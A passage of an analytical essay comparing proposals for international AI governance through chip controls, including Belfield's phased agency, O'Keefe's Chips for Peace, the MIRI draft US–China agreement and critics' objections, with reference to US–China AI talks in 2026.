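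In phase 1, members would set up chip identities and a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. Governments would also share limited information about large data centres and cloud computing jobs.

Phase 2 adds a chain of custody, which would give every company a reason to check its customers, and random audits. Belfield thinks random audits would probably catch diversion because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The numbers bear this out if the compute threshold is high. Suppose a registry lists a million H100s and someone has diverted 12,000 of them, about enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random and ask to see the chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

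1 − (1 − 0.012)^300 ≈ 97%

A 10^24 FLOP run over the same period takes only about 120 chips. If those were missing, the same 300 checks would have a 3.5% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need to check about 30,000 chips for a 97% chance. Random audits therefore work much better for Belfield's proposal, which focuses on models above 10^26 FLOP, than for a treaty with a low limit.

In phase 3, members would require security mechanisms on the chips themselves, which they could do because all the latest chips are made on their territory. Besides location checks and remote off-switches, Belfield suggests chips with slower links, which members could sell to states they did not trust with large clusters. Another mechanism would allow a large training run to start only after several parties had each approved it cryptographically.

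Members would withhold large quantities of state-of-the-art chips from states outside the agency's system only in phase 4, and would restore supplies if a state began to comply. Belfield especially wants to prevent "compute havens", whose weak rules would attract AI developers as the low taxes in tax havens attract companies.

Governments could begin the first three phases without settling the harder political questions, because these phases would strengthen existing export controls even if nobody ever agreed to the fourth. The Chip Security Act would let the American government take some of these steps for its own exports. Phase 4 is much more demanding, because the agency would first have to be set up and earn enough trust for states to accept its judgements. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades, and notes that nuclear inspectors got their model inspection agreement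 only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the IAEA was founded.

### Who would belong

The proposals start from different groups of countries because they rely on different kinds of strength. O'Keefe's group is the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Belfield needs only the five places where the companies at the chain's most concentrated steps are based. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a looser network of democracies that would also pool electricity, land and capital, and they regard Pax Silica as a good first step towards it.

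| Proposal | Core members | Why these | Terms for others | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | United States and democratic allies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the UK | Over 90% of the supply chain's value | Open to most states that accept the three commitments | Left open |
| Belfield | United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Home to the few firms that control the hardest steps | Chips for states that comply with the agency's safeguards | Probably outside at first; separate agreements later |
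| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | United States and other democracies, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, India and EU members | Combined industry, energy and capital | Better access to chips for coalition members | A rival to stay ahead of |

O'Keefe's figure measures the allies' share of the industry, which is a poor indicator of who can stop production. A country may add little to the chain's total value yet be the only source of a part that every fab needs. The 10% outside the alliance could also include something its members cannot quickly replace. Belfield's list of five is closer to what enforcement requires, though it leaves out Germany, which supplies lasers for EUV machines.

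JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student's comment on O'Keefe's proposal, recommends instead that the club include countries that could become technologically independent, even if they do not share its members' outlook, because they might otherwise form a rival coalition. China fits that description best.

### What the threat of exclusion can achieve

Conditional access should work best on countries that want many AI chips and cannot make them. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example. According to Winter-Levy, the Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while Washington considered a partnership with Microsoft that involved American chips. The deal also reportedly came with security rules. So a buyer will make significant concessions to get chips, but these mainly helped the United States in its rivalry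 with China. They are weaker evidence of whether a government would let foreign inspectors examine its own AI projects.

The same case shows how a supplier can lose influence by making chips too hard to get. Microsoft complained about the long wait for export licences, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China cited the delays as proof of American arrogance. Saudi Arabia, which also faced restrictions, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the AI developer Zhipu. Winter-Levy doubted that China could spare many advanced chips for export in 2024, so these ties were not yet a full alternative, but they suggest that buyers start looking for one before they need it.

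Buyers also have to believe that the reward will last. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI computing power to most of the world. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as a signal that the United States was willing and able to control access. By July the government had rescinded the rule. A state that had passed new laws in return for a better place in that system would have gained little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a more durable version that the United States would negotiate with its allies. A treaty would also help, since one administration could not rewrite the terms as easily.

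Belfield argues that states could not escape the penalty by stockpiling, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A state that could not add to its stock would indeed fall behind. If the computing power used to train notable models keeps doubling every six months, rivals' training runs would be 16 times larger after two years. But the state could still use its old chips to exceed a fixed limit on training compute. With 10,000 H100s at the time the club expelled it, it could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 28 hours and a 10^26 FLOP run in about four months. Exclusion would keep such a state from the frontier, but would not stop it from training models that the club considered dangerous.

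China is the hardest case. The club can form without China's consent, but can influence China only while it needs the club's chips. American controls already restrict China's purchases, so it would lose less from exclusion than a country that now buys freely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, which suggests that admission would still be valuable to it. O'Keefe acknowledges that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". He leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

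Belfield replies that the export controls will continue anyway, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to have them relaxed. The second claim is hard to believe given his own plan. A state would have to take part in the International AI Agency to receive large numbers of chips, yet he expects the agency to consist of American allies and not include China, partly because of fears of espionage. Unless the agency could certify non-members, China could not qualify for those chips.

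Belfield expects "agreements with adversaries" at a later stage. By then the allies would be running a joint project to build frontier AI, and they could reassure China by sharing redacted risk assessments and perhaps allowing inspections. Belfield thinks a state that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten escalation. The allies' club makes negotiation more attractive only if China expects fair terms, and it could also provoke cyberattacks, a blockade or threats of military strikes.

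### Restraining the members' own companies

The club also has to control the companies most likely to build dangerous systems, and nearly all of the leading ones are American. Keeping China behind does not slow the competition among them. JOLT Digest noted in 2025 that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law and relied heavily on voluntary commitments, so the club's leader had not met O'Keefe's first condition.

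O'Keefe concedes that his plan works best when private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may be lenient towards companies they see as national assets, and stricter rules may be even harder to apply to their own military projects. He would address this by combining inspections and peer review with pressure from influential members. That could work on a small member, but it is hard to imagine the others expelling the United States, which holds most of the chips.

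In principle, the allies could cut off the United States, since the Netherlands could withhold EUV machines and Taiwan could withhold processors. Belfield considers a related case, in which allies shut out of an American AI project pool their resources and build their own. He thinks this possibility might give them some bargaining power, but doubts that it is credible, because the East Asian suppliers depend on the United States for defence against China.

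Belfield would also use chips to discipline companies within each country. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. This is an advantage because a regulator could act before a dangerous model existed, but the approach would be difficult to use against the largest firms. Google designs its own chips and, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

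Belfield's more radical solution is the joint project, which would get the newest chips first and might eventually be their only buyer. Companies would either join it or work with smaller models. He compares it with purely private and purely national projects on seven criteria and ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It would restrain companies more than it would restrain the American government, which he expects to make the main decisions and consult its allies.

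### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Both proposals borrow from nuclear controls, which limit who can build a bomb by restricting access to enriched uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the comparison furthest and argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to produce, and more of either gives a more powerful result. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark performance. This supports the importance of chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so there is no fixed minimum like the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

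In some respects, chips should be easier to control than nuclear materials and equipment. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. The controls would also affect few products, since only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Chips also lose much of their value within a few years, while enriched uranium stays usable for a very long time.

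Other differences between AI chips and nuclear material favour smugglers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that border guards can detect radioactive material with instruments, but chips give off no such signal. O'Keefe adds that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A refusal to sell them therefore deprives the buyer of much more, and inspectors have more legitimate activity to look through.

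A chip is also more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like uranium, because it can be used again to train another model. The trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium, and chip controls do little once someone has stolen or published the model's weights. O'Keefe's plan therefore needs its rules on protecting weights as much as its export controls. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear framework altogether and argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

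The political history of nuclear control is less encouraging for a club of allies than the name "NPT for AI" suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons within about a decade. The two superpowers then formed a tacit partnership to stop the spread, which led to the NPT in 1968, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

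Belfield's founding group contains no such rival. It more closely resembles COCOM, the Western group that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and O'Keefe says his Chips for Peace proposal could look much like COCOM at first. COCOM could operate without Soviet agreement, but it gave the Soviet Union no reason to limit its own weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI will remain unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make their competition stable.

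## The view that an agreement must start with the United States and China

A club of allies would leave out China, the country that could do most to undermine it. Another approach starts with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which would inspect each other and use their combined influence to bring in every other country. The most detailed version is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They admit that the political will does not yet exist.

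### Why these two countries

Neither the United States nor China can stop the AI race alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the nearest developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A deal between the two would therefore have to expand, but it would give them some time to recruit other states.

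An agreement between the United States and China would also remove a weakness of the allies' club, whose customers can turn to China. If both powers applied the same export rules, a state outside the agreement could not use one supplier's offer to get looser terms from the other, and it would find it harder to persuade either to shield it from sanctions.

Inspectors would also need China's cooperation. Factory records in Taiwan and South Korea would show how many chips had been made there, but only the Chinese government can let foreigners into Chinese fabs and data centres. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States and China hold more than four-fifths of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and their governments could open it to inspection.

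An agreement needs both the United States and China, but they may not want one. The United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose both countries' secrets. Scher and colleagues think leaders would accept these drawbacks if they believed there was even a 10% chance of human extinction. A leader who considers the danger negligible has much less reason to sign.

### The limits on training and chips

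The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level of leading models in 2025 because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would make a fixed limit steadily less safe.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those weights, but they might still prevent large modifications.

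To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, would each have to approve the run in writing. The rule would apply in every member state, so a French or Brazilian developer would need permission from both the United States and China. Exemptions could cover, for example, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

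Any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster that small would need about two years to reach the amount of computation at which training is banned. The rule also counts the chips' total memory, which makes it harder to spread a banned training run across many small sites. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, though some would have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

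### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. It would also appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates the monitoring. The Council could add members later. Until it did, the other parties could suggest amendments but would have no vote on them.

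Scher and colleagues give the two countries this power because both lead in AI and no agreement could work without them. A small council could also change the rules faster. The technical body would pass everything it collected to both governments, and each would compare it with its own intelligence and judge for itself whether the other was complying. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union also left verification to the two sides.

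The double veto could weaken enforcement against the founders. A party that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The same rule appears to cover a formal finding that a country has broken the agreement.

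If one founder blocked an inspection, it would look suspicious, and the other would still have its satellites, its informants and its inspectors at declared facilities. If these sources didn't reassure the other founder, it could only take action itself or leave. Between the two founders, the agreement would therefore last only as long as both preferred it to an AI race. Smaller members would have less freedom, because the Council could order inspections and call for sanctions against them without their consent.

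### Article VI and the trade in chips and machines

Article VI of the draft covers the supply chain. Monitoring would start at the fabs that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. The technical body would then track each AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility, using records and inspections like those described earlier. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

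The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer:

| Product | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Consent of every Council member | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

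In the last row, "advanced" means made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and computers. A state that stayed out of the agreement could therefore have trouble buying many chips besides those used for AI.

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because chips usually go out of date within a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. They especially fear that a state might join an agreement, build up its own chip industry with imported equipment and then withdraw. Suppose two states withdraw, one having bought 50,000 H100-equivalents and the other able to make 50,000 a month. Three years later, the first still has at most 50,000 ageing chips, while the second could have made 1.8 million more.

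The remaining parties could slow the second state down by withholding memory, spare parts and repairs. A state with only a processor fab would soon run out of memory chips, but one that had also built memory and packaging plants could continue for longer, perhaps until its machines broke down. ASML's EUV machines also have remote kill switches, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from the campaign group PauseAI.

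With such a low training limit, however, selling the chips themselves is also risky. The first state's 50,000 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in less than six hours. They would still pose much of this risk when they went out of date in a few years, so the presumption of approval is safe only if a departing state actually gives up its chips.

The Council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, to stop members from stockpiling chips they could use after leaving. If chips last four years, a limit of 250,000 H100-equivalents a year would eventually hold the world's stock at about a million. Scher and colleagues would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

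Article VI would let American companies sell China their best chips if the chips went into monitored facilities, which would give China a strong reason to join. The United States could still block sales of EUV machines to China, but China could also stop ASML from supplying a new fab in Arizona, because the draft requires the Council's consent for transfers of machines "within or between Parties". American negotiators would probably find that veto harder to accept than the chip sales.

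### Dealing with states that stay outside

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, describes in a post several ways that countries outside the agreement could damage it. They might try to build superintelligence themselves, or host researchers who wanted to escape the rules. A member could secretly move its own forbidden work to one of them. Companies in these countries could also undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, which would give those competitors a reason to lobby against joining.

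The team does not think every country has to sign at the start. It says the United States and China would "necessarily be key players", along with countries that control crucial links in the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. It also considers states that already have very large numbers of AI chips vital to include. It argues that once the coalition contained China, the United States and their close allies, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

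New members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and could own and make AI chips under supervision without fear of attack. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The major powers would do much of the early work, when there were more outsiders to watch and fewer members to share the cost.

Besides losing access to chips and machines, non-parties could face import bans on their AI services. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The draft would still let non-parties rent chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips, but members could end this access too.

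If these measures failed and a state seemed to be building superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions". They would normally try sanctions and visa bans first. They could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

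### Leaving the agreement

A party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition that Scher and colleagues take from older arms treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would hand control of its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to the Council, or permanently disable them under supervision. It could still face protective actions afterwards if it resumed dangerous work.

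These terms would deter countries from joining only to get chips. They go further than any withdrawal clause Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties, and they depend on a government cooperating when it has the least reason to. North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions. For the United States, leaving would mean giving up or destroying hardware that accounts for a large part of its technology industry's investment. It is hard to see how China could force the United States to do that, or how the United States could force China.

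Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards but leave them out of the draft. Each power could install kill switches in the other's clusters. New chips could require regular licences from several governments, or members could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. All of these would work without the departing state's cooperation. They would also let a rival shut down peaceful services during an unrelated crisis, so a government might refuse to join.

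### Every country at once, or a cap on production

PauseAI (2024) wants a summit to produce a treaty that all UN member states sign. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs above a certain size. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety. This rule would cover models that have more than 10^12 parameters, use more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or are expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The FLOP limit is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

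A universal treaty would be fairer, since smaller states would help write the rules instead of having the United States and China set them. It would also leave no safe havens. But if the treaty had to wait for every signature, one government could delay it or demand concessions. Even if every UN member signed, the treaty would leave out Taiwan, which is not a member and whose manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. PauseAI also urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, but accepts that none can be expected to pause alone for long.

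*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) starts from the producers and places much more weight on production caps. Under its proposed "Compute Pause Button", national authorities would give chipmakers quotas and license any output above a set threshold. This is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on expected legitimate use. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose its licence and its supply of materials and machines.

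Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as states that could set quotas, perhaps in a "Chip Producers Alliance". A cap among these producers could slow the growth of AI for everyone who depends on their chips. Without China, though, it would also raise the price of those chips and so give Chinese manufacturers a larger market. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite OPEC, the oil producers' group, as a precedent for coordinating output, but OPEC also faces competition from producers outside the group. The caps would work much better if the United States and China had already agreed to them.

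### Whether two powers could bring in the rest

Most countries would give up fairly little by joining. They have no company that trains models near the limit, and their hospitals, banks and universities mainly need to run models that already exist. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow a joint American and Chinese lead, since most countries with many AI chips depend heavily on trade with one or both. The NPT gives this some support, since it grew to 191 parties after the United States and the Soviet Union backed it.

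The exceptions to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are a serious problem for the comparison. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by their own standard a treaty as successful as the NPT would not be enough.

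Force would also be harder to use against some states than others. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would risk a much larger war. The agreement would have to rely on keeping new chips out of such a state, which would not affect the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Russia, France and Britain, would join only if it suited their interests.

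The suppliers are in a better position to bargain. For each sale of ASML's most important machines, the Netherlands would need permission from a council on which it had no seat. The founders could offer it a seat, but every new member would add another veto.

Taiwan is harder still, because China claims it as its own territory. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose copying this arrangement, which would avoid the question of whether Taiwan can sign as a state. However, the draft's technical body would give both founders all the information it gathered, so the Chinese government would receive production data from TSMC's fabs.

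The United States and China could probably recruit most buyers of chips, especially those without large stocks. But a bilateral agreement could not control chip production without the suppliers, so the two countries would have to negotiate with them, perhaps before announcing a deal.

### US–China talks after Shenzhen

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their agreement. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, then exchange information and open secure channels, and only later negotiate limits. Talks between the two governments in 2026 have covered some of these early steps.

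In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). After they met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. As of 12 November, the channel was still under development, and the governments also planned to share methods for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

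The two governments use different terms for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one still uses "AI". The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean that the governments are discussing a ban on superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

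Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. One covers "any military decisions", while the other rules out autonomy only for "major military actions", which would allow much more automation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

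Controlling chips would do little to verify such a promise. Running a model in a command centre takes far less computing power than training one, and an inspector who counted chips could not tell whether an officer had approved a strike. The understanding could still help by giving the two governments practice in negotiating about AI.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a definition. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a plan to count chips.

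| Step in Scher and colleagues' gradual route | Position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration against certain uses of AI | Understanding on military AI, known mainly from Bessent's account |
| Promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure | Not announced |
| Secure channel between officials | Agreed in September, in development in November |
| Yearly confidential reports on powerful systems, their hardware and data centres | Not announced |
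| Advance notice of very large training runs | Not announced |
| Training limits and monitoring of chip production | Not announced |

The two countries were moving apart on chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few while it tried to build its own supply.

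Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would give up that lead, and sales of its best chips to China would normally be approved if the chips went into monitored facilities. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, but Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

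## The view that chip controls are a poor basis for international rules

The allies' club and the US–China agreement both depend on advanced chips staying scarce and on other countries accepting rules enforced through them. Critics of chip controls doubt that these conditions will hold. Some expect chips to matter less as AI changes. Others think that refusing to sell chips drives buyers to make their own, or object to a few countries deciding how much computing power everyone else may have. Most of these critics are writing about American export policy, so not all of their arguments apply to a treaty.

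### Whether chips will remain a chokepoint

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, accepts that restricting hardware made sense in the Cold War, when a computer's power depended almost entirely on its physical parts. But it calls the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint for AI outdated, and gives three reasons.

The first objection is that chip controls are hard to enforce. Demand for AI has made smuggling very profitable, and chips reportedly reach China through grey markets in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Brokers and resellers have helped spyware spread in a similar way, despite regional export controls and trade bans. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

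Chatham House's second reason is that developers now improve models in ways that need little extra computing power, such as more efficient algorithms and cheaper ways to run a finished model. It accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. But DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data, which is training material generated by software.

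The third reason is that countries also compete to put AI to use. A small model built for one task can be worth a lot to a business without needing the best chips, so a country could lag behind in building the most advanced models and still gain a great deal from AI.

This last point matters least for an agreement on dangerous training, which does not need to stop a hospital from using a small model. Efficiency gains matter more for a treaty than for export policy. A country that only wants to stay ahead can use better algorithms too, but a treaty's fixed limit on training becomes steadily weaker as algorithms improve. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. The parties would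 have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make hidden chips harder to find in time.

CNAS replies that computing power still matters despite gains in efficiency. Advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more of it, and the companies with the most chips can run the most experiments in search of further gains. CNAS also questions the DeepSeek example. DeepSeek's R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and came out a little over four months later, and many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's answers. If so, DeepSeek's low costs depended partly on OpenAI's large clusters. Beijing calls American accusations of this kind "groundless" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

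The American rules of November 2026, which restrict the computing power that Chinese firms can rent abroad, provide a better test. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent expects to take longer to develop a future model because of its reduced access. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call. Alibaba may scale back its data-centre plans. Both companies would like looser rules, but have little reason to exaggerate their problems to investors. If Chinese developers fall further behind over the next year or two, chips are still a chokepoint. If they keep pace, Chatham House will look right, unless smuggled chips explain their progress.

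### Whether denial creates rival suppliers

A buyer that loses its supply, or expects to, will accept a worse product from a supplier it trusts. Its orders give that supplier the money and experience to improve the product, and eventually the original seller loses its leverage. Winter-Levy reports that supporters of wide exports point to commercial satellites, where American controls may have helped foreign space industries grow at the expense of American firms.

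China is the main example for chips. Its state semiconductor fund is putting close to $100 billion into the industry, according to CNAS. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues puts its 2025 share at 55%. This drop doesn't show that the controls increased Chinese production, because a ban reduces Nvidia's share even if Chinese firms make no more chips. Output would be a better measure, and Chinese chipmakers still cannot meet domestic demand.

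Refusing to sell chips to other countries could also create foreign customers for Chinese chipmakers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, consider what would happen if the United States drastically limited chip exports to the whole world. Other countries would have a strong reason to support Chinese chipmaking if it became their only reliable source. Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further restrictions on chipmaking machines, or even lift existing ones, which would let Chinese manufacturers catch up quickly. A suppliers' club that refused too many buyers could therefore lose its most important members.

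Some critics conclude that the United States should sell chips widely and early. Once a country has built its data centres and software around American products, switching becomes expensive, and Chinese competitors lose the sales they need to grow. Industry sources told Winter-Levy that this was one justification for Microsoft's partnership with G42. Huang also wants to maximise exports, subject to national security, though Nvidia would profit. CNAS recommends a compromise in which the United States and its closest allies keep the largest training clusters and supply other partners with computing power below the frontier.

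Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China tested the idea, with poor results. By then Beijing was urging companies to use Chinese chips. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them despite holding some American licences. The episode fits both sides' explanations. Critics of the controls can say that the offer came too late, after years of restrictions had taught China not to rely on American suppliers. Supporters of the controls can say that a government willing to turn away better chips to protect its own industry would have sought independence anyway.

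Buyers' dependence on a seller also helps to enforce rules only if the seller might stop selling, and buyers know this. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned it could not depend on the goodwill of American business leaders.

The best reply to the fear of rival suppliers is to sell finished chips but withhold the machines that make them. Khan recommended this for American policy in 2021, and Scher and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their draft treaty. Extra orders and subsidies produce more Chinese chips only if the fabs can expand, and money alone cannot buy an EUV machine. The critics' case would be much stronger if Chinese output rose faster after the November rules than before, or if buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia began ordering Chinese chips in large numbers. Control of the machines would be working if output stalled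 despite the subsidies and demand.

### Who has the right to set the rules

In November 2026 the United States and nine other participants in Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and cause the members' own companies to lose markets.

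Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of China's position in July. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he opposes stretching the concept of national security and placing one country's security above that of others. He wants a recognised role for the United Nations and closer alignment of countries' rules and technical standards. He also warns against "new historical injustice in AI".

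In the speech, Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says it has 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

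China may object to chip tracking as well as to being refused chips. In September the US embassy in Panama presented a pilot platform that verifies the origin and custody of cargo for AI infrastructure, much as a chip registry would. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's response that exclusive groupings would not help Latin America develop. The ministry would probably react the same way to a chip registry run from Washington, though it did not reject supply-chain records in principle.

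Poorer states have a different reason to worry. If an agreement capped the world's chips today, countries that already had large data centres would keep them, and the rest might have to rent computing power indefinitely. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule shows how this could happen. It put most countries in a middle group and allowed each up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if the country had an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could build more there if they met American security conditions.

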